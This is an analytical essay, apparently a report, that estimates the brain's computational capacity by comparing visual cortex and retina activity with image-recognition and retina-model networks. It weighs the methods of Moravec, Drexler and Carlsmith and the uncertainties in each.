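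Mouse experiments show that V1 activity depends on more than the image the animal sees. In one that Carlsmith describes, Stringer and colleagues showed mice ImageNet pictures and recorded from V1 while the animals moved spontaneously. The movements predicted some of the activity, and the neurons that responded to pictures also carried the movement signals. In another, mice ran down a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places, and their V1 responded differently to the same landmark depending on where the mouse thought it was.

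V1 also fills in missing visual input. When people watch a grating that seems to rotate but skips some positions, brain imaging detects V1 activity for the skipped orientations. A simple image classifier doesn't fill in missing input, and its weights stay fixed, while neurons in the visual cortex keep learning.

Researchers have measured the mixture in monkeys. By showing the same pictures repeatedly, they can separate the variation in a neuron's firing that depends on the picture from the rest. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1. The picture accounted for less than 15% of the variation in 141 of them, and for about 28% on average in the other 166.

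Carlsmith turns this into a rough figure for a. About half of the neurons respond usefully to the picture, which explains 28% of their variation, and a network trained to recognise objects can predict about half of that:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07

So *a* might be at least 7% in V1, if the other neurons contribute nothing. But he did not explore the idea far, and explained variation is a poor measure of shared work. The unexplained part could be noise, signals about movement, or visual processing that the network lacks. The explained part may also mean little. Konrad Kording, another of his interviewees, pointed out that a trivial fact about a computer can explain half of the variation in its transistors' activity.

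One could instead start from the stimulus and count the neurons that serve it. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* does this for a patch one degree across, about the width of a finger at arm's length, lying three degrees from the centre of gaze. The method multiplies the area of V1 that serves the patch by the depth of the cortex and the density of neurons. It then keeps only the neurons that send signals to higher areas and, as a stricter condition, only those tuned to orientation. This gives a count for one very small judgement, the tilt of a pattern. Recognising a dog takes many such patches and several later areas, where it is less clear which neurons matter.

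### What scans and energy measurements can isolate

Functional MRI is too slow and too coarse to give a reliable value for *a*. It tracks blood flow, which rises where neurons are active, so it can show which regions work harder when a person looks at pictures than when the same person listens to speech. But blood flow responds over hundreds of milliseconds, and the response can outlast the stimulus. At ten pictures a second, a new one arrives every 100 milliseconds. At best, a scan can single out a cortical column, which contains 1,000 to 10,000 cells by one estimate Carlsmith cites. No scan at that resolution could separate picture signals from movement signals when the same neurons carry both.

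Energy measurements have a similar limit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that 28% of the neocortex's energy maintains the resting voltage of neurons, 10% maintains that of other cells, 13% goes to spikes and another 13% to reversing the ion flows that spikes cause. A region's energy use therefore includes upkeep as well as signalling, and measuring it doesn't show what the spikes are for.

Drexler argues that ignoring such data makes his estimates conservative. He uses volumes, which assumes that all tissue is equally active. If the visual cortex is more active than average while someone looks at pictures, its share of the brain's current activity is larger than its share of the volume, and the true f is higher than his. This is a reasonable point about r, but it doesn't help with a, because the extra activity may go into judging how far away the dog is rather than naming it.

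### Uncertain but bounded

Drexler accepts most of these difficulties. He notes that even low-level vision is mixed up with attention, context and feedback from higher areas, and that the resemblance between neural networks and the visual system is weaker at later stages. He expects the ambiguity to be worse for speech and translation.

He nonetheless claims that f is bounded. The visual cortex is about 20% of the brain and devotes substantial resources to extracting features much as an image network does. He says it would be difficult to argue that f for these aspects of early vision is above 0.1 or below 0.001. With r at 20%, the upper bound corresponds to early feature extraction using half of the visual cortex, and the lower bound to it using 1/200.

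The argument needs only the lower end of this hundredfold range. For GoogLeNet at ten pictures a second, the lower bound of 0.1% gives an R of about 33, and the upper bound gives about 3,300. R would fall below 1, putting the brain ahead, only if f were below 3 × 10^-5, which is less than a thirtieth of the smallest value he thinks anyone could easily defend.

How hard it is to defend a smaller value depends partly on the measure. A thousandth of the brain's neurons is 86 million, which is nearly a third of the neurons in V1 on the lowest count. If the network's work takes the equivalent of 1% of V1, that count gives an f of 3 × 10^-5, the value at which machine and brain are equal. On the highest count, f would be ten times larger. Both values are below Drexler's bound, though neither view of V1 seems absurd.

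### The horse and the wheelbarrow

Carlsmith raises the more basic doubt that there may be no true fraction at all, however small. He asks "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" If there is no true fraction, a cautious lower bound such as "at least a millionth" is no safer than a bold guess.

The analogy, which he adapted from one by Nick Beckstead, is better than it looks. A wheelbarrow holds up a load, but someone has to push and steer it. A horse uses the same leg muscles to hold up the load, push and steer, so no part of the leg corresponds to the wheelbarrow. Similarly, if the neurons that respond to a picture also carry signals about movement and position, no part of V1 corresponds to the classifier.

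Drexler can reply that f, as he defines it, depends on the activity a neural system would need to do the machine's job, whether or not any part of the brain does that job. Similarly, one can ask how much muscle it would take to hold up a wheelbarrow's load, even though no horse has muscle set aside for that. The definition also determines how to count activity that serves more than one task. Suppose naming an object takes ten units of activity, eight of which also serve reaching for it. Drexler's definition counts all ten, because a system that only named objects would need them all, even though a brain that gave up naming would save only two.

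He could add that image networks and the visual cortex detect some of the same features, whereas a wheel and a leg have no internal workings in common. Carlsmith grants part of this, saying that if *a* means anything, it should be large enough to explain why researchers can see the parallels in brain scans and recordings of single neurons.

But nobody has built the neural system in Drexler's definition. Guessing its size requires deciding how much of the activity in the existing visual cortex to count, which was the original problem. Carlsmith considers asking how much smaller or more efficient a region could be if evolution rebuilt it without the task, and finds that just as hard to answer. Shared features don't determine how much to count either, since a small group of neurons could detect the same edges as a large one.

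The objection seems to me to weaken the lower bound more than the whole method. The brain and the computer do recognisably similar things in early vision, so a very small f would still need an explanation there. But when they share only the final answer to a task, it is hard to say what would make one value of f more correct than another.

### Which tasks suit the comparison

Some tasks give absurd results even when f is easy to estimate. Suppose a person spends ten minutes multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head, and this uses a tenth of their brain's activity. A computer needs one FLOP to do the same, so C is one FLOP every ten minutes and B is one FLOP a minute. By this measure, an ordinary laptop would have more computing power than all human brains combined.

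The mistake is to treat the effort a brain puts into multiplication as a sign of its capacity. Evolution did not shape brains to multiply large numbers, so people do it slowly and indirectly, using memory and attention. They use a great deal of neural activity to do very little arithmetic. This makes f large and B small, so the machine looks far better than it is.

Board games have the same problem. A person may concentrate about as hard on draughts as on Go, but programs need very different amounts of computation to match people at them, so the two games would give very different figures for the same brain. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the neural resources people use for noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go are any simple function of the FLOP/s that programs have needed.

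The size of a task's answer also doesn't show how much computation the task takes, so one has to look at the computation itself. People produce only about 10 to 40 bits of information a second when they type, speak or play the piano, according to measurements Meister cites in his conversation with Open Philanthropy. The prime factors of a large number are also a short answer, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation, though Meister sees no evidence that ordinary human tasks are like this.

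Recognising objects is a better test because animals have always needed to tell food from predators. Natural selection has had a very long time to improve the tissue that does it, so the resources the brain uses should depend to some extent on how hard the task is, though the brain may use more than the minimum. Meister points out that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single variable, probably because one neuron would be too unreliable.

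By the same reasoning, understanding speech should be a better task for the comparison than transcribing or translating it. Writing is a recent invention, and many people never learn a second language. If brains do these tasks indirectly, as they do multiplication, the comparison will overstate the computer's ability relative to the brain's.

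## Estimates from the retina

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into neural signals. Estimates based on it avoid the main problem with the visual cortex, because neuroscientists largely agree on what the retina does. It sends its output through the optic nerve and receives very little back, so almost all of its activity serves early vision. If a program could do everything the retina does, the share of the retina's activity needed for the program's task (*a*) would be close to 1. The uncertainty is instead in *r*, the number of times larger the brain is than the retina, and in whether the two are similar enough for that number to be meaningful.

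### What the retina computes

Rods and cones, the cells that detect light, pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Two other classes, horizontal and amacrine cells, carry signals sideways. A human retina has about 100 million neurons, most of them rods, but only about a million ganglion cells, so each fibre of the optic nerve carries information about a small patch of the image.

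Many ganglion cells compare the light at the centre of their patch with the light around it, so they respond weakly to even lighting and strongly to an edge. Others respond to changes over time. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) describes a simple scheme that accounts for much of this behaviour. Each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light at nearby points over the last fraction of a second, and its output synapse cuts off the negative values. A ganglion cell then adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells, giving each its own weight. Cells of one type use roughly the same weights everywhere on the retina, so the scheme is a convolution, a cut-off and a second weighted sum, much like the first layers of GoogLeNet. Different weights produce the 40 or so types of ganglion cell.

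The retina is also easy to study because an experimenter can remove it from an animal, project pictures onto it and record the signals it would have sent to the brain. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the middle of the brain is much harder to study this way, where nobody knows which features of the spikes matter.

### Moravec's calculation

Robot vision programs were already finding edges and motion in video by the 1980s, which suggested a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats the output of each ganglion cell as one detection of an edge or a movement. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for such a detection. With a million ganglion cells and about ten images a second, the retina comes to

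10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he takes to be about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by this ratio gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

The figure of 100 is reasonable for a small filter. A weighted sum over a patch of 7 by 7 pixels takes 49 multiply-adds, or 98 FLOP. An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, since programs also use instructions to fetch and compare data, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The rate is more doubtful. People can't tell separate frames apart above about ten a second, but they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, as Carlsmith notes and Moravec acknowledged.

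The factor of 100,000 looks wrong. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and in later work he put its weight at 0.02 grams. Carlsmith also cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a weight of 0.4 grams, 20 times Moravec's figure. That area is too large, because an eyeball about 24 millimetres across has a total surface of about 1,800 square millimetres, and the retina lines roughly two thirds of the inside. At Sarpeshkar's thickness of 0.16 millimetres, the retina's volume is about 0.2 cubic centimetres. The brain would then be about 7,500 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method would give a little under 10^13.

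In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec checks his result against chess. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and counts this as support for the figure. But an efficiency of 1/3 or 1/1,000 seems about as plausible, and those would put the brain at about 10^13 or 3 × 10^15 instructions a second.

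### How the figure moved

Moravec's estimate for the brain rose tenfold twice, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10^13. For his 1998 book he kept the same retina figure, 10^9, but scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

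The 10^13 estimate is hard to reproduce from his later numbers. With 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the scaling factor is 1,000, which gives 10^12. Getting 10^13 would require 10^12 neurons in the brain, a number people still thought possible in the 1980s.

Merkle made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He also allowed 100 additions for each comparison of centre and surround, but assumed that each ganglion cell makes 100 comparisons a second, which gives 10^10 additions a second for the retina. His sources put the brain at 10^10 to 10^12 nerve cells, 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, so he estimated 10^12 to 10^14 additions a second for the brain. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the estimate is about 10^13. Merkle calls his range "in good agreement" with Moravec's estimate, but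 the agreement is weak evidence because the two calculations share a method and most of their inputs.

Both leave out much of what the retina does. Its ganglion cells can signal a moving object's position ahead of where the photoreceptors' delay would place it, and some respond when a flash is missing from a regular series. The retina also adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, though a spiking neuron can signal only about a hundredfold range. It also helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Carlsmith, who lists these functions, concludes that Moravec's figure is at least incomplete.

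### Networks that predict the spikes

Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. If such a network reproduced the signals of every ganglion cell, it would do everything the retina does for the brain, including functions nobody has discovered yet. Carlsmith bases his estimates on two of these networks.

| | Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019 | Batty and colleagues, 2017 |
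|---|---|---|
| Animal | Salamander | Primate |
| Type of network | Three-layer convolutional | Two-layer recurrent |
| Input | 50 × 50 grey pixels, last 40 frames | 31 × 31 pixels, plus the network's previous state |
| Time step | 10 milliseconds | 0.83 milliseconds |
| Accuracy | Correlation above 0.7 | About 80% of explainable variance |
| FLOP/s per ganglion cell | 10^7 | 10^8 |
| FLOP/s for 10^6 cells | 10^13 | 10^14 |

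A retina's response varies between showings of the same film, so no model can predict it perfectly. The part of the response that repeats is called explainable variance. In the salamander recordings, the correlation between repeats is about 0.8, so 0.7 is a good score for a model.

Stephen Baccus, who worked on the salamander network, explained its arithmetic in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020). The first layer applies 8 filters at 36 by 36 positions, and each filter covers 15 by 15 pixels in all 40 frames. This takes 187 million FLOP per time step. The second layer takes another 10 million, and the last takes about 11,000 for each ganglion cell. At 100 steps a second, the network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell's response.

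Each additional cell adds very little computation because the cells share the network's first two layers. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells the network models. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell. Baccus could easily imagine 2,500 cells, one per pixel, which would raise the total only to 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Carlsmith uses the 10^7 figure but says he has no clear sense of the right number of cells. With ten cells per network, the whole retina would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^13.

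Newer work suggests that sharing on this scale is realistic. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a network that predicts activity at 17,272 sites on the axons of mouse ganglion cells, recorded in ten sessions. That averages about 1,700 sites per session, though several may belong to the same cell. One set of convolutional layers extracts the features, and each site adds only a small readout.

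For the primate network, Carlsmith estimates about 53,000 multiply-adds per time step, or 10^8 FLOP/s. He was unsure how much the computation would grow with more cells, so he counted the whole network's computation toward a single cell. If cells could share some of it, the estimate per cell would be lower.

Neither network reproduces a human retina. Both took small black-and-white inputs from a narrow range of scenes and did not adapt to changes in lighting. Baccus's laboratory had not checked whether its model captured the correlations between cells, which most researchers think carry information. Baccus still thought that full models were close and that scaling up fairly small networks of this type would probably be enough. E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, was less optimistic in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky*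 (2020). His laboratory had recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he thought even this might be too little data, since no experiment can show a retina every possible scene.

### Recent models and their cost

Deep networks are still the most successful models of the retina, according to the review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025). Two layers are often enough to model its responses to still pictures that flash on and off, but modeling its responses to natural films seems to require at least three.

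In *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) rebuilt the salamander network and tested it on three of the original recordings, where it reached correlations of 0.57 to 0.59. Its number of weights implies a first layer of the same size as the one Baccus described, so it should also need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Reducing the input from 40 frames to 20 lowered the correlations modestly, to between 0.50 and 0.55. It also nearly halves the computation, because the work in the first layer is proportional to the number of frames.

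On one recording, a network whose units change continuously over time reached a correlation of 0.57 with 54,000 weights, while the convolutional network reached 0.59 with 281,000. The smaller network also ran faster on the same chip. The gap in accuracy was wider on the other two recordings, but the result suggests that the convolutional network uses more computation than the task requires.

### Why copying spikes costs so much more

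Moravec allows 1,000 operations a second for each ganglion cell, while the salamander network uses about 9 million, even when its computation is divided among 2,500 cells. The network updates 100 times a second instead of 10, which accounts for a factor of 10. Each filter is a weighted sum over 15 by 15 pixels and 40 frames, which takes 18,000 FLOP instead of 100, a factor of 180. The network calculates about four of these sums for every ganglion cell, and its later layers add another 20% to the computation. Multiplied together, these factors account for the whole difference.

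The filters are so large because a cell's firing in any hundredth of a second depends on the images shown over the last few tenths of a second. A program that detects only edges and motion can compare a few neighbouring pixels in successive frames. The network also repeats some work. The screen in the salamander experiments showed 30 pictures a second, so about three consecutive frames contain the same picture, and the network processes each of them separately.

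The number of synapses in the retina is another reason to think the networks use more computation than necessary. Sarpeshkar puts it at about 10^9, though Carlsmith could not tell where the number came from. One multiply-add per synapse every 10 milliseconds would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the estimate from the salamander network. Sarpeshkar counts one multiplication per synapse about 12 times a second and gets 10^10, the same as Merkle's estimate.

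Carlsmith also points to EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that at ten pictures a second needs roughly as much computation as the salamander network. It names the objects in colour pictures of 260 by 260 pixels, while the salamander network takes only 50 by 50 grey pixels. The classifier presumably has to find edges to identify objects, so it probably does some of the retina's work and much that the retina doesn't do.

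On the other hand, spreading the network's computation over 2,500 ganglion cells assumes one pixel per cell. A human retina has about five cones per ganglion cell, or about a hundred photoreceptors counting rods, and a network with input that detailed would need more computation in its first layer.

### Which target is right

The right target depends on the purpose. An artificial retina has to produce something close to the natural spikes, because the rest of the patient's brain is adapted to them. Baccus says that a model which matched each cell as well as the cell matches itself, and also captured the correlations between cells, would "almost by definition" capture all the information the retina sends to the brain. A machine with its own vision system doesn't have to send signals to a brain, so it needs only the information in the spikes and can represent it in whatever way suits its hardware.

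The work the retina does therefore seems a better target than its spikes for comparing capacity. An accurate copy of the spikes shows how much computation would be enough, but some of the detail may make no difference to what an animal sees. Accuracy scores can't show which details matter, because a model that missed a tiger in the bushes, to use Baccus's example, might lose only a tiny fraction of its correlation.

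Moravec chose the better target, but his estimate left out too many of the retina's functions. Those functions may not each need a separate program. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (Taylor, Zenke and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking network trained on natural films to predict the scene about 100 milliseconds ahead, under constraints that imitate energy limits. The network developed motion anticipation and responses to skipped flashes, and it also predicted how real ganglion cells respond. If one fairly simple objective produces this much of the retina's behaviour, the full job may take far less than 10,000 times the computation Moravec estimated. A retina estimate of 10^10 to a few times 10^11 FLOP/s seems more believable than either extreme, though nobody has built a complete artificial retina that runs on that much computation.

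### From the retina to the brain

Scaling an estimate from the retina to the whole brain requires choosing a measure of size. Carlsmith compares five measures, and the table shows his results for all three retina estimates. Mass and volume share a row because they give the same scaling factors.

| Scale by | Brain relative to retina | Moravec, 10^9 | Salamander network, 10^13 | Primate network, 10^14 |
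|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^20, a factor of 100 million. The choice of retina model accounts for a factor of 100,000 and the choice of scaling for a factor of 1,000.

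Much of the variation within the rows comes from the retina. Mass and volume have ranges only because Moravec and Sarpeshkar disagree about how big a retina is. The range for neurons depends on whether the count includes photoreceptors, which make up most of the retina's cells. The range for synapses reflects uncertainty about the brain's total. The energy figure has no range because it comes from a single calculation by Sarpeshkar. He based it on his estimate of the retina's weight, so the factor is too low if that estimate is too high.

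### Volume or neurons

Anders Sandberg, who has studied how to simulate whole brains, challenged Moravec's use of volume in a published commentary on the 1998 paper. According to Carlsmith, he argued that volumes are not comparable "due to the differences in tissue structure and constraints", and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that two small neurons can evolve just as easily as one large one. The retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so in his view neuron count reflects how the tissue came to be divided, while volume reflects the energy and materials the animal needs for it.

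Moravec's estimates work out to 10 instructions a second per neuron for the retina and 1,000 for the whole brain. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much as the average retinal one. He adds that 1,000 instructions a second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, and that his estimate is for efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at once.

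The cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons but little of its mass, supports Moravec's objection to counting neurons. Synapse counts support it too. By Sarpeshkar's figure, the retina has about 10 synapses per neuron, while the brain has at least 1,000. If most computation happens at synapses, scaling up from the retina by neuron count underestimates the brain's computation.

Sandberg is right that volume also has problems as a measure. Much of the brain is white matter, and the retina has very little equivalent wiring. Leaving out the white matter would cut the volume factor roughly in half, but this correction is small compared with the error in Moravec's figure for the size of the retina. With a retina of 0.2 cubic centimetres, volume gives a factor of about 7,500, which is within Carlsmith's range for neurons. This removes most of the disagreement between volume and neuron count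 and leaves the synapse count as the outlier.

### Is retinal tissue typical?

Any of these factors could still give a misleading estimate if the retina works differently from the rest of the brain. Sandberg objected that the retina is highly optimised and has a very regular layout, so it could bias the result. It also has to be thin and transparent enough for light to reach the photoreceptors, which lie behind the other cells.

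Baccus thought feedback might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. Signals in the retina mostly flow one way, but regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. This could make the exact timing of spikes matter, perhaps to a millisecond, in which case a model with steps of 10 milliseconds would be too coarse. Using one-millisecond steps would take about ten times as much computation, although he expected that a model could track timing in some way that took less. Cortical neurons can also have tens of thousands of inputs, far more than retinal neurons have.

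Learning is another difference. Researchers have looked for sophisticated forms of learning in the retina, such as the storage of images, and have not found them. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that the brain is probably much more changeable than the retina, but that the difference is likely one of degree. Circuits that can change require more resources and are more likely to malfunction, so he expects them to have evolved only where they help. This difference matters less for Drexler's ratio, which excludes the formation of long-term memories.

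The retina may do more computation per gram than average brain tissue. Carlsmith reports Moravec's view that evolution may have made the retina more computationally dense than most of the brain because vision matters so much to survival. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retina is not particularly simple. It probably has about a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating a brain, and expected human-level AI to need less computation because it could use methods better suited to silicon. Some cortical neurons need a more complicated model than retinal ones do, but he estimated that this would raise the computation needed by about a factor of two.

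Chichilnisky calls the retina "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for the brain, but admits that he is biased as a retina expert. Baccus and Meister have also spent their careers studying the retina, so they could have the same bias. Still, Baccus said only "maybe" when asked whether neurons in the cortex need about as much computation as those in the retina.

### Drexler's cross-check

Drexler used Moravec's 10^14 to check the results from his own tasks. A 1 PFLOP/s machine would have ten times that capacity, which gives an R of about 10. He argued that the true ratio is higher because the average activity in a given volume of brain is "presumably less than that of activated retina" (quoted in Carlsmith). After adjusting for this, he put R above 100.

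That adjustment requires brain tissue to compute less than a tenth as much as the same volume of retina, and the other measures give little support for this. On Sarpeshkar's figures, the brain is about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina and uses about 4,000 times as much energy, so they use about the same energy per gram. The brain also appears to have more synapses per gram than the retina.

Correcting the size of the retina gives nearly the same result for a different reason. Multiplying Moravec's retina estimate of 10^9 by 7,500 instead of 100,000 gives a whole-brain figure of 7.5 × 10^12 and an R of about 130. But this still depends on his estimate of how much computation the retina does. If we instead assume one multiply-add per synapse every 10 milliseconds, the same factor gives 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain and an R of about 0.7. Basing the retina estimate on the salamander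 network lowers R to about 0.01.

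## Recognising objects and the visual cortex

Three published estimates start from object recognition, which the visual cortex performs on images the retina has already processed. All three use neural networks that label photographs, and together they put the whole brain between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Recognising objects is closer than edge detection to what people mean by seeing, but its brain share f is much harder to estimate. A network that scores as well as a person on one test may also do far worse on another.

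### Drexler's estimate

Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute starts from GoogLeNet, whose performance at telling 1,000 classes of image apart he considers comparable to a person's. At ten images a second he puts the task cost at 10 GFLOP/s, so f_PFLOP is 10^-5. He takes the visual cortex to be more than 10% of the brain and supposes that extracting features as GoogLeNet does would need the equivalent of about 1% of it:

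f = 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-3

R = 10^-3 / 10^-5 = 100

B = 10^10 / 10^-3 = 10^13 FLOP/s

With the full count of GoogLeNet's operations, R is about 33.

Drexler gives no evidence for the 1%, but his conclusion would hold even if that figure were far off. The break-even share of 3 × 10^-5 is about 2.6 million neurons, a fortieth of the number in one retina. The comparison would favour the brain only if it needed fewer neurons than that to recognise the objects in ten pictures a second.

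### Carlsmith's three scenarios

Carlsmith uses a newer network, EfficientNet-B2. *EfficientNet* (2019) reports that the network's five best guesses include the right label for 94.9% of test pictures, and that it uses 1.0 billion FLOP per picture. Running it ten times a second takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith took this rate from the neuroscientist Won Mok Shim, who told him researchers broadly agree that humans can recognise at most about ten images a second.

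He then guesses what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to this kind of task, and how much more computation the network would need to really match people.

| Scenario | Share of visual cortex | Share of brain, f | Extra computation | C in FLOP/s | B in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^11 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^12 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
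| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 10^13 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Each f is a range because Carlsmith puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The occipital cortex holds about 6%, which favours the lower B in each pair. The high scenario uses V1 on the advice of Dario Amodei, who considered it the cautious choice because image networks plausibly also do some of what later visual areas do.

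The tenfold increase allows for the difference in resolution, since EfficientNet-B2 takes in roughly 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The hundredfold increase reflects the computation required by BiT-L, a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. The thousandfold increase includes another factor of ten, which he says he "basically just pulled" out of thin air.

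For a 1 PFLOP/s machine, the scenarios give values of R from 100 down to 0.003. The extremes seem less likely than the middle, because the two guesses should be correlated. It would be odd for the brain to use only 1% of V1 if human recognition takes a thousand times EfficientNet-B2's computation, or to use a tenth of the visual cortex if it takes only ten times as much.

Carlsmith holds these numbers "very lightly" and uses them mainly to check his mechanistic estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A vision-based estimate well above 10^17 would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to cover 1% of V1. He takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

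### CoAtNet-7 and V1

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets a far larger network against V1 alone. CoAtNet-7 needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per picture, 2,600 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. The post gives V1 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so at ten pictures a second

B = (86 × 10^9 / 280 × 10^6) × 2.6 × 10^12 × 10 ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

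A 1 PFLOP/s machine would then have an eighth of the brain's capacity. Scaling by volume instead, with V1 as about 1% of the brain, would lower the estimate for the whole brain to 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The network would draw about 13 watts at this pace, compared with 0.18 watts for V1.

The calculation treats the network's task as equivalent to all of V1's work. The author chose V1 to exclude kinds of thinking that networks clearly don't do. But f is too high because V1 does much besides helping to label pictures, and too low because naming an object also takes later brain areas, and nobody knows which error is larger.

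The author had collected most of the figures before noticing how much more the visual cortex does than the network. It handles a far more detailed image than the network's 512 by 512 pixels, and it joins the blurred fragments from successive eye movements into one scene. It also follows motion, keeps track of objects that disappear from view, and may build something like a three-dimensional model. The author knew of no program that came close to people on these tasks, and concluded that the starting assumption, that an algorithm already covers the work of this brain region, "doesn't hold up".

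The published figures for EfficientNet-B2 and, apparently, CoAtNet-7 are counts of multiply-adds, so C and B should be doubled in both estimates. The same difference in counting probably explains why *EfficientNetV2* (2021) lists the network ResNet-RS-420 at 64 billion FLOP per picture, while *CoAtNet* (2021) lists it at 128 billion.

### How good people are at ImageNet

The human score behind these comparisons comes mostly from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a test of two trained annotators, who, like the networks, had five guesses per picture. The first labelled 1,500 pictures and got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet's competition entry got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. The second labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's error rate on those pictures.

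But Drexler counts the computation for a single pass, whereas the entry used 1,008 passes. The single-pass error of about 10% is still between the two annotators' error rates, though closer to the weaker annotator's. EfficientNet-B2 matches the stronger annotator's 5.1% error in one pass, so Carlsmith's choice of network is easier to defend.

The test measures knowledge as well as vision. People need a lot of practice to compete with networks because they have to learn 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. The labels are also imperfect. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a finding that roughly 20% of the pictures have more than one valid label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, the official label isn't the object people would pick as the main one. A network can gain points by learning which object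 the dataset's makers tended to choose, which has little to do with vision.

A fairer version of the test accepts every valid label. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of networks on such a version and compared them with people who had taken it. Of these networks, 111 (30%) scored within the human range and four scored above it, so human-level labelling is now common by this measure.

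Assigning an ImageNet label takes a person much longer than a tenth of a second, so the published estimates combine the accuracy of someone looking carefully with the speed of someone glancing. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these two ways of looking by asking 153 people two-choice and multiple-choice questions about 960 pictures. On the two-choice questions, people who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat the people who glanced, but only six beat those who looked carefully.

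A person shown ten pictures a second can only glance at each, so the lower score is the right one to match at that pace. A network could probably match it with less computation than it would need to equal a careful annotator. In this respect, the published estimates use too high a standard for the machine.

### Where labelling falls short of seeing

In other respects the comparisons are too generous to the computer. Image networks often did badly on photographs unlike those they had trained on. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, shows everyday objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and Carlsmith reports that existing networks performed 40 to 45% worse on it. The following year, BiT-L raised the best score on ObjectNet to 80% when allowed five guesses, using about a hundred times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2.

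Part of such a drop can come from the test itself. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) examined ImageNetV2, a newer set of pictures for ImageNet's classes, and traced a substantial part of the lower scores to pictures with several valid labels. ObjectNet scores can be biased because developers often test on only some of its classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which presents a strong general-purpose image network, adds a test on the full set to remove this bias.

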